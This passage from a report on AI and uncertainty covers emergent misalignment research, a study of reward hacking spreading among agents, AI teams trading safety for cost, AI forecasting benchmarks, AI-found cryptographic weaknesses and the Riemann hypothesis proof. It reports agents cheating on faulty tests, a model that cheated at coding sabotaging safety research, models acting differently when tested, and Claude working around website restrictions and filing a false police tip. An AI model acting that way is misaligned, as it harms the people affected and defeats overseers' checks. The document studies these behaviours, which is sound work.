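Some of this spread comes from differences in measurement, since the rate depends on which questions researchers ask, which AI model judges the answers and where they set the threshold for a bad one (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). A low rate can also mean little by itself. In an experiment described in *Position* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on odd but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) still counted as misaligned. That is slightly more than the 4% another team found after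 training a model on deliberately bad code.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned.

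Evans (2025) ended a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour in advance instead of discovering it by accident. Partial answers came within about 17 months. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined how models represented prompts before the harmful training. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure how close a test prompt is to the average training prompt. The closer it was, the more "evil" the answer tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. Li and colleagues used the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger. Their method shows which questions a harmful dataset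 will affect most, but a developer first needs to know whether the dataset is harmful.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) took up that earlier question in *Alignment Forecasting*. They combined 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, into more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will clearly increase one kind of failure. They determined the answers by training the models and giving them multiple-choice tests.

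Their forecaster is a small statistical model with four inputs:

- how often that failure appeared in other training runs
- how strongly the data push a model towards it
- how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the untrained model already chose the bad answer

The forecaster was fitted on weaker models and tested on 426 cases involving stronger models and new datasets. In comparisons between a case where the failure increased and one where it did not, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better). The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, and forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.172.

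That is a gain, though a developer would still get many unpleasant surprises. Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data. The resulting models did better on most of the multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. The study covers only one type of training, on sets of 1,000 examples, and only failures that somebody has already named.

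Even so, emergent misalignment went from unimagined to partly forecastable in less than two years, between November 2024 and September 2026. This is a single case, and perhaps a favourable one, because the misbehaviour was lurid and easy to reproduce, so dozens of researchers studied it. A less striking effect might take much longer to become forecastable.

Tests might also miss a subtler trigger. In one of Evans's later experiments, a model was trained on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, when they also included something poisonous. The model gave ordinary advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. An average over ordinary test questions would have shown almost nothing wrong. Testers can try more subjects, but they can't know in advance which ones matter. Models may also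 behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which makes test results in general a weaker guide to behaviour in use.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Anthropic had found the effect outside artificial datasets, in a setting close to the company's normal training. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to try to sabotage safety research. The company had also been using some internal models, built without safeguards for testing, before it noticed that they were partly misaligned.

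### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some AI behaviour appears only in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that returns the answer the faulty test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem.

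Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it and had no earlier work to look at.

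Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. For the three OpenAI models in the next table, the share of cheats rose with the number of accepted cheats in that record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat did not always deter later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives later agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejected one still gives them the method.

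In networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted a single cheat. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheating agents after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

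It is less clear that the results should have surprised anyone. Vaid did not survey outside expectations, and had predicted from research on human conformity that acceptance would encourage copying. Other researchers had already seen reward hacking pass between agents. The experiments do show that testing an agent alone can give a badly misleading picture of how it will behave in a team.

Vaid's result is consistent with Baumann and Starnini's argument that an agent behaves in a group as it did in testing if it gets the same prompt. The agents in Vaid's teams got different prompts from those in testing, because they could see other agents' work. Vaid therefore recommends that testers show agents the graded work of others. A tester who did so would have found the problem in an afternoon, so this uncertainty is treatable once somebody thinks of the test.

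The rates may not apply elsewhere. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents were copies of one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Yet Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Someone choosing a model for its honesty in teams would draw opposite conclusions from the two studies.

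### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Prediction fails in a different way for AI teams whose members all try to do the job well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, which put the average at $1,445 per patient or more. The agents therefore had to give up one of the two goals.

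Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. This pattern of larger gaps for more capable models did not hold in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models in that task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The two scores measure different things, so only the order of the models can be compared across tasks, not the size of the gaps.

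Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that tests of single agents do not let an operator forecast how a team will behave, and that a team's good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. This is closer to evidence of untreatable uncertainty than anything in the work on insecure code, because it concerns whether measurements from one setting apply to another. An operator can always test the exact team and task in question, but 10 models, 20 tasks and 5 ways of organising a team make 1,000 combinations. At 30 runs each, about the number in this study, testing them all would take 30,000 runs, and the operator would have to redo part of the work for each new model. Even if none of the 30 runs for a combination ended in disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

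Knowing the cause of a failure can make up for missing tests. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Each programmer tended to work only on its assigned part. Srinivasan and colleagues found that 84% of the gap disappeared after they accounted for those three behaviours. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual review did not work reliably.

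An operator who knows this can cope with not knowing the exact odds of failure by building a safer team for a new task. But the explanation held up less well in the news task, all the models came from one company, and the researchers chose two main tasks on which earlier work had found that teams did worse.

### Predicting abilities before training

Companies want to know what a new model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can use scaling laws to predict its average error, but its ability at a particular task is harder to predict. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an earlier study by Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On others, ability appeared suddenly, fell as models grew, or fell and then rose again. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that two models with nearly the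 same average error can differ substantially in what they can do.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, a formula that predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the computing power used in training. The two findings may be compatible, because a formula that works for one company's training recipe may fail when the recipe changes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such simple patterns as common under controlled conditions, but notes that later stages of training can shift a model's abilities substantially without changing the computing power spent on the main stage.

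Better methods are reducing the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a program that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. But the program requires accuracy data from early in a training run, so it helps a company decide whether to continue training, not whether to begin. A small average error can also hide a few large ones, which could include failing to predict a sudden jump in a dangerous ability.

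*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a method for predicting such jumps. Researchers fine-tune today's models on a task the models cannot yet do, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how far this threshold moves with different amounts of fine-tuning, researchers can estimate which future model will be able to do the task without any.

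For most people this uncertainty is short-lived, since anyone can test a model's abilities after its release. It can be untreatable for those who must commit before then, such as an investor in a new data centre or a language school planning three years of courses around what translation software will be able to do.

### AI against superforecasters

AI can reduce uncertainty about the wider world only if its forecasts are good. The best-known test of this is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI notes that a model cannot have learned the outcomes of the test's questions in training, because nobody knows them yet.

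Superforecasters were clearly ahead only a few model generations ago. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. By July 2026 the institute thought that several systems had probably caught up, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, which is almost no evidence that either side is better. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15.

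The benchmark has two types of question. "Dataset" questions come automatically from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. An AI system matched the superforecasters on these in May 2026, and 17 systems were ahead of them in preliminary results by July. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events with no long record. In July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, the first named system to do so.

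Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is weak on the human side, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

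The market questions have a more serious problem. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it by more than chance could explain across so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. AI has therefore matched the best people on these questions, but neither has been shown to add information beyond the market price.

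*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026) reports a similar check on both types of question. It compares AI systems with a simple rule that uses crowd forecasts and past frequencies but no language model. Only the paper's own AI system was significantly better than the rule overall, and it gained most on the dataset questions.

Tests outside ForecastBench are less favourable to AI or less certain. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters. That test used questions that had already resolved, and a few of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. A live test on 64 markets was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate. In results from the forecasting site Metaculus, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's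 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, general-purpose models were close to the site's crowd forecast in May 2026 but still far behind its professional forecasters. Those results leave out systems built specially for forecasting.

So AI's clearest advantage is on questions with long records, where a statistician could usually have worked out reasonable odds already. AI forecasts are still useful there, because no town council would pay a panel of superforecasters to predict forty local statistics every month, but it could afford an AI system that does so and would get the odds in time for its decisions. Questions that people could not answer with any budget are a harder test.

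### Long-range and unimagined events

The July results are broken down by type of question but not by how far ahead the forecasts reach, which cannot be very far. Systems can join the main ranking 50 days after entering, and the Cassi entry that Dominus examined has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, so by July its forecasts could have been checked against events only about two months ahead. Decisions about a power station or a degree depend on events much further away.

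Long-range AI forecasts take years to test. If researchers collect ten-year forecasts from an AI system now, they cannot score them until 2036, when nobody will be using that system. They cannot test it on old questions instead, because its training data includes the outcomes. Even a perfect score on questions about the near future would not show how fast accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead, whether or not prediction has a theoretical limit.

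Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Chen and colleagues also asked leading general-purpose models to predict which datasets would cause which failures. On a test set in which half the answers were "yes", GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. The small statistical model reached 69.7% because it had learned from the results of earlier training runs. The general-purpose models lacked those results, and their general intelligence and wide reading did not make up for this.

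*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title partly from questions about which of several technical approaches will solve a research problem by a given date. Even these questions are easier than predicting a real discovery, because the correct approach is among the options given.

Someone has to write the questions for every such benchmark. Before November 2024, no prediction market could have included a question about whether training a model on insecure code would make it admire Nazis, because the idea had not occurred to anyone. A forecaster who would have answered correctly could not have helped, and accuracy scores don't measure the ability to think of the question.

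Researchers could test that ability separately. They could ask an AI system for a hundred surprising effects that fine-tuning might have on a model, run an experiment for each, and count how many occur. This is feasible because fine-tuning costs little and a ruined model harms nobody. A list of a hundred surprising ways for a race between governments to end might be just as valuable, but researchers could not test it by experiment.

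## Recorded events in which AI added or removed an uncertainty

Researchers came across emergent misalignment in a laboratory, but AI has also surprised people outside experiments, including bank engineers and a police department. Four questions help to compare such events: whether anyone had imagined the event beforehand, whether anyone could have given it a useful probability, who remained uncertain, and how long the uncertainty took, or is likely to take, to treat.

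### Weaknesses in widely used encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two sides use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set up and very hard to reverse. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) describes the two main families. RSA, published in 1978, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which people have studied for about 350 years. Elliptic-curve cryptography came later, is more efficient and uses shorter keys.

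On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the American government first. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, had urged the operators of those networks to move to newer algorithms faster.

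The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that some of the algorithms AI companies were finding would break cryptosystems already in use, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use.

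Mathematicians proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, so well-chosen curves had survived about 41 years of public scrutiny. Under a traditional rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, if a system has gone n years without a break, the chance of one during the next m years' worth of scrutiny is m/(n + m + 1). For one ordinary year, that is 1/43, or about 2%. If AI allows ten years' worth of attempts in one year, it is 10/52, or about 19%. Nobody had measured how much AI speeds up the search for a break, so nobody had good grounds for choosing between the two figures.

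After the announcement, what people knew depended on whom they worked for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, tried to work out the secret from the NSA's wording. The agency had told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, and it accepted RSA as a stopgap. He inferred that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agency mentioned no big advance in quantum computing.

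Others disagreed with parts of this. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, advising people to assume that RSA is affected too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories. A company that relied on RSA could find expert support for either an orderly or an urgent replacement. Within hours of the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched for nearly 17 years moved their coins to safer addresses.

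For outsiders, this uncertainty was untreatable only because others kept the answer secret. Publishing it would have settled which algorithms were weak, but it would also have helped attackers. Insiders did not know how soon a hostile government or criminal group would make the same discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He had access to the facts when he made this judgement, but he gave no odds.

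The weaknesses existed before AI revealed them. But AI did create part of the uncertainty, because someone hostile might now find them with their own AI system. Soghoian also suggests that the NSA may have known about the weaknesses all along. If it did, the companies' report to the NSA told it nothing new, although they revealed the weaknesses to everyone else.

### A remedy prepared for a different danger

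The remedy was available before the weaknesses were found. SMBlog recounts that the NSA urged organisations in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then in 2015 told those that had not yet moved to wait for algorithms that would resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, ran an open process to choose such algorithms and published the first in 2024. These "post-quantum" standards were designed with quantum computers in mind, but they also use different mathematics, so according to Anthropic and OpenAI they don't share the newly found weaknesses.

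Installing quantum-resistant encryption takes longer than announcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants to move its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said about 70% of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

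Once a bank has replaced its algorithms, the chance of an attack on the old ones no longer matters for its new messages, but it still matters for old messages that an adversary has recorded to read later. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas nobody will care about most people's shopping history by then. For the longest-lived secrets, part of this uncertainty could therefore last for decades after the replacement.

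The remedy is also uncertain. On 30 November Anthropic published another AI result, a faster quantum method for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured lattice problems behind some of the main post-quantum schemes can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers in theory. The method is useless in practice at present because, according to SMBlog, it would need a quantum computer far too large to build.

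Experts drew different lessons from this. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two main standards over the long run. Valsorda found the result reassuring, since it suggests that AI companies have been attacking the new standards and have managed nothing better. Both reactions make sense. A failed attack is evidence that a standard is strong, but how much evidence depends on how capable the attacker is, and the companies will have better models next year.

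Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes than during a planned move to new ones. The attack on HAWK, for example, exposed a weakness in a proposed scheme before much of the world depended on it. Green made an exception for the case in which AI undermines every hard problem that cryptographers might use. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any further work. During a long halt, people who would warn the public would test the new standards less thoroughly, while researchers in other countries could continue.

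### Claude's actions on real websites

In the second case, the surprise came from what an AI system did. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, during tests and the company's own use of the model. In most cases Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

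Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* covers the best-known incident. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents to be minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

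Whether anyone had imagined this depends on how specifically it is described. Many people expected AI agents to do unauthorised things online, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face that same July. Probably nobody had foreseen a false lead in a murder investigation. The general description is enough for a company deciding whether to give test models access to the live internet, but a police department deciding how to screen its tips needs the specific one.

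The company could best estimate the odds, because it could divide the incidents it found by the number of runs in which a model had live access. That figure would still be too low if some incidents went unnoticed. If agents did something of this kind five times a month and each case took two months to discover, the company's count would be about ten too low at any moment. The website owners would have had more difficulty estimating the odds, since a false tip from an AI system can look like one from a person.

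Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That prevents repeats in those tests, but it does not supply the missing rate or cover what customers' agents do. Treating the uncertainty would require logs that record each action, someone or something to read them promptly, and a way for website owners to report what they see. All three are feasible, so people could treat this created uncertainty within months if the companies made the effort, at least for common kinds of action. Rare, harmful actions would still need far more runs to measure.

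### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A week after the website report, AI removed an old uncertainty about elliptic curves. The American standard adopted in 2000 includes several curves, each with a "seed", a long number that a scrambling function turns into part of the curve's definition. Anyone can repeat that calculation, so nobody could have chosen a curve first and invented a seed to match. But the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and it could in principle have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

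Anthropic announced the origin of the seeds on 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. An internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

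Checking such an answer is much easier than finding it, because a researcher only has to run the generator and compare its output with the published seeds. Each seed has 160 binary digits, so a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of matching a given seed. The match is therefore overwhelming evidence of where the seeds came from. It is weaker evidence about the NSA's motives, though it makes a hidden back door much less plausible.

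Before October, engineers could imagine both an innocent and a sinister origin, but had no record of similar cases from which to work out the odds. Some coped by avoiding the NSA's curves and using Curve25519, whose designer had published reasons for the choices behind it. If Valsorda's reading of the December advisory is right, this did not protect them from the new danger, because the weakness affects Curve25519 as well as P-256. Less than seven weeks after learning that P-256 probably had no planted weakness, its users had reason to suspect a natural one. The number of uncertainties stayed the same, but the new one matters far more.

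### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many primes lie below any number x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for large x, the error in this estimate grows no faster than about √x times the logarithm of x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion. The estimate is too high by 38,263, and if the hypothesis is true, the error can be no more than about 1.1 million.

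Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

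Everyone in the field had considered that the hypothesis might be true, and most thought it was. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of cases, but this is a poor basis for estimating the probability that it is true, because some patterns in number theory hold for an extremely long stretch and then fail. The Mertens conjecture, another claim about whole numbers, held for every number anyone had tested. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, and no one has yet identified a specific number for which it fails.

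Few decisions outside mathematics depended on whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. Programs that create encryption keys have to find large primes, and they usually do so with a test that has a small chance of error. Repeating the test makes that chance as small as the user likes, so engineers did not need the hypothesis. Mathematicians did, because many theorems began with "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and they could not know whether the conclusions were true.

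A university planning its mathematics department in 2020 had no good way to estimate the chance of a proof by 2027. The proof also settles that question, but only by happening, just as the arrival of 1970 settled Keynes's question about wealth-owners.

### Whether the solved questions were ever deep

The Riemann hypothesis involved at most Knightian uncertainty. Mathematicians may have lacked a well-founded probability that it was true, but they agreed on what it meant and what would count as a proof. It stayed extremely hard for 167 years without causing any dispute over models or values.

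The seeds come closer. Engineers asked where the numbers came from, which has a checkable answer, but their underlying concern was whether they could trust the NSA, and they disagreed about the odds of that. Claude answered the question about where the numbers came from, but people who distrust the agency for other reasons can still distrust it.

In both cases the answer was hard to find and easy to check, which suits AI well. Thousands of bad guesses matter little if a computer rejects them all. Checking is not always so easy, even in mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, points out that anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, but a subtle speed-up may need a formal proof, and experts may then have to confirm that the theorem says what people think it says. Confirming this was a small problem for the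 Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and famous.

The two successes are weak evidence that AI will soon remove uncertainties such as how governments will behave if they can read each other's old messages, because no program can check an answer to that kind of question. They are much better evidence that well-defined questions can go from untreatable to answered within days, with little warning.

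### Two older surprises

New technologies surprised people long before AI. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, and it produced 15. The explosion was far larger because fast neutrons split the lithium-7 in the fuel into helium, another neutron and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels the explosion. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, but assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing.

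The designers could not have allowed for this reaction by widening their margin of error, because a margin covers only the processes in the calculation. Yet the uncertainty was treatable in principle. Physicists could have measured fairly easily how lithium-7 behaves under fast neutrons, if anyone had thought it worth doing.

The physics became clear quickly, and planners could raise their estimates for later bombs in the same series. One of them, Romeo, exploded less than four weeks later and produced 11 megatons instead of the 4 originally predicted. The people downwind waited much longer for answers. Fallout reached the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. American authorities let the islanders return in 1957, but the islanders left again in 1985 because they feared that the island was still contaminated.

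Damage to the ozone layer is the opposite case, in which nothing dramatic happened for decades. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. The gases were neither flammable nor very poisonous, so they looked safer than the chemicals they replaced. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out only in 1974, about 44 years after first use, that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

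The odds did not become steadily more reliable once scientists knew the mechanism. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it had cut this to 2% to 4%. A year later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before they had reliable odds and while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole. This was 13 years after the discovery of the mechanism and about 57 years after CFCs were first used. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

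### What a handful of cases can show

| Case | Imagined beforehand? | Useful odds beforehand? | Who remained uncertain | Time to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | Yes | No | Most users; insiders too, about attackers | Months to about four years; decades for recorded secrets |
| Actions on websites | In general, probably not in detail | Only for someone with complete logs | Website owners and the public | Two months to detect and report the police tip; no reliable rate yet |
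| Curve seeds | Yes | No | Engineers choosing curves | About 26 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Only a confident guess | Mathematicians | 167 years |
| Castle Bravo | No | No | Bomb designers and islanders | Weeks for the physics, decades for the islanders |
| CFCs | Not until 1974 | No | Everyone | 44 years to discovery, 13 more to control |

The four AI cases show that AI can both add and remove uncertainties, but not which it does more often, because people remember them for being striking. Suppose AI added 10 uncertainties in a year and removed 100, and journalists covered half of the additions but only one in twenty of the removals. Readers would hear of five of each and conclude that the effects balanced. The bias could just as easily favor removals, since companies like to announce solved problems and may keep quiet about embarrassing ones. All four cases also involve Anthropic,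 so they partly reflect what one company chose to investigate and publish.

No one knows what would have happened without AI, either. A mathematician might have found the weakness in the encryption next spring, or never. The seeds might have remained a mystery until the last people who knew about them had died. The false police tip is an exception, because there would have been no tip without Claude. In the other cases, AI may only have changed when people learned something, and no one can say by how much.

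The worst gap in this list of recorded events is that it contains only what somebody has noticed. A 1950 list of the dangers of new chemicals would have left out the ozone damage from CFCs, which had been building for about 20 years. AI chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022. If one of their effects took as long to discover as the ozone damage did, people would discover it around 2066.

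## Economic and insurance data

Economic data cover more of people's day-to-day responses to AI than a list of striking events does. Newspaper archives show how often journalists connect AI with economic uncertainty, and insurance contracts show which AI losses insurers will cover for a price. The contracts are better evidence of whether anyone can estimate the odds, because an insurer who gets them wrong loses money, while a journalist risks no money by calling something uncertain.

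### Counting uncertainty in newspapers

The most direct economic measure is the AI Uncertainty Index, which Juan Reyes (2026) introduced in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*. Reyes, a doctoral student at King's College London, adapted a method other economists had used to track uncertainty about government policy.

He started with 34,187 articles that Factiva, a news archive, had filed under AI or related subjects such as automation. He kept those from 20 news outlets (ten American, seven British and three from the euro area) and dropped editorials, opinion columns, interviews and press releases, among other things. An article then had to contain at least one term from each of three groups:

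- **AI:** phrases such as "machine learning", and names such as ChatGPT, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Apple
- **Economy:** words such as "growth", "job", "wage", "productivity" and "recession"
- **Uncertainty:** words such as "uncertain", "unpredictable", "unknown", "volatile" and "risk"

For each outlet and month, Reyes divides the number of matching articles by the total number published. He then divides this share by its standard deviation for that outlet during 2016–2022, so that an outlet with erratic coverage does not dominate. Finally, he averages the results across outlets and rescales them so that the average for 2016–2022 is 100.

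Suppose 0.5% of one newspaper's articles match, and that share has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Dividing the share by its standard deviation gives 5. For a second newspaper, a share of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points give 3, so the average of the two is 4. If the average in the base period was 0.8, and that is set to 100, the index is now 500. Matching articles are then about five times as common as in the base period, but this does not mean that people are five times as uncertain.

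In *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index*, which accompanies the published figures, Reyes notes that a reading of zero means no article matched that month. The current version uses articles retrieved as of January 2026. Factiva sometimes updates its archive, so a later search could give slightly different readings.

### What moved the index

The index rose around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model, in January 2025. Reyes identified these events by reading the articles behind each spike. This is a weak test because AI events are common. His list has at least one AI event in nine of the twelve months of 2023, so a spike in a random month would probably also have had an event to explain it.

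The gap between the index and its predicted value is more informative. Reyes used a statistical model to predict each month's index from earlier economic data and the index's own past. The index was 4.8 standard deviations above the prediction in January 2025, the largest gap in the series, and 2.4 above in October 2023. In March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, it was within two standard deviations of the prediction, so that jump looks less sudden than the other two. However, the index was 4.6 above the prediction in May 2023, when OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate.

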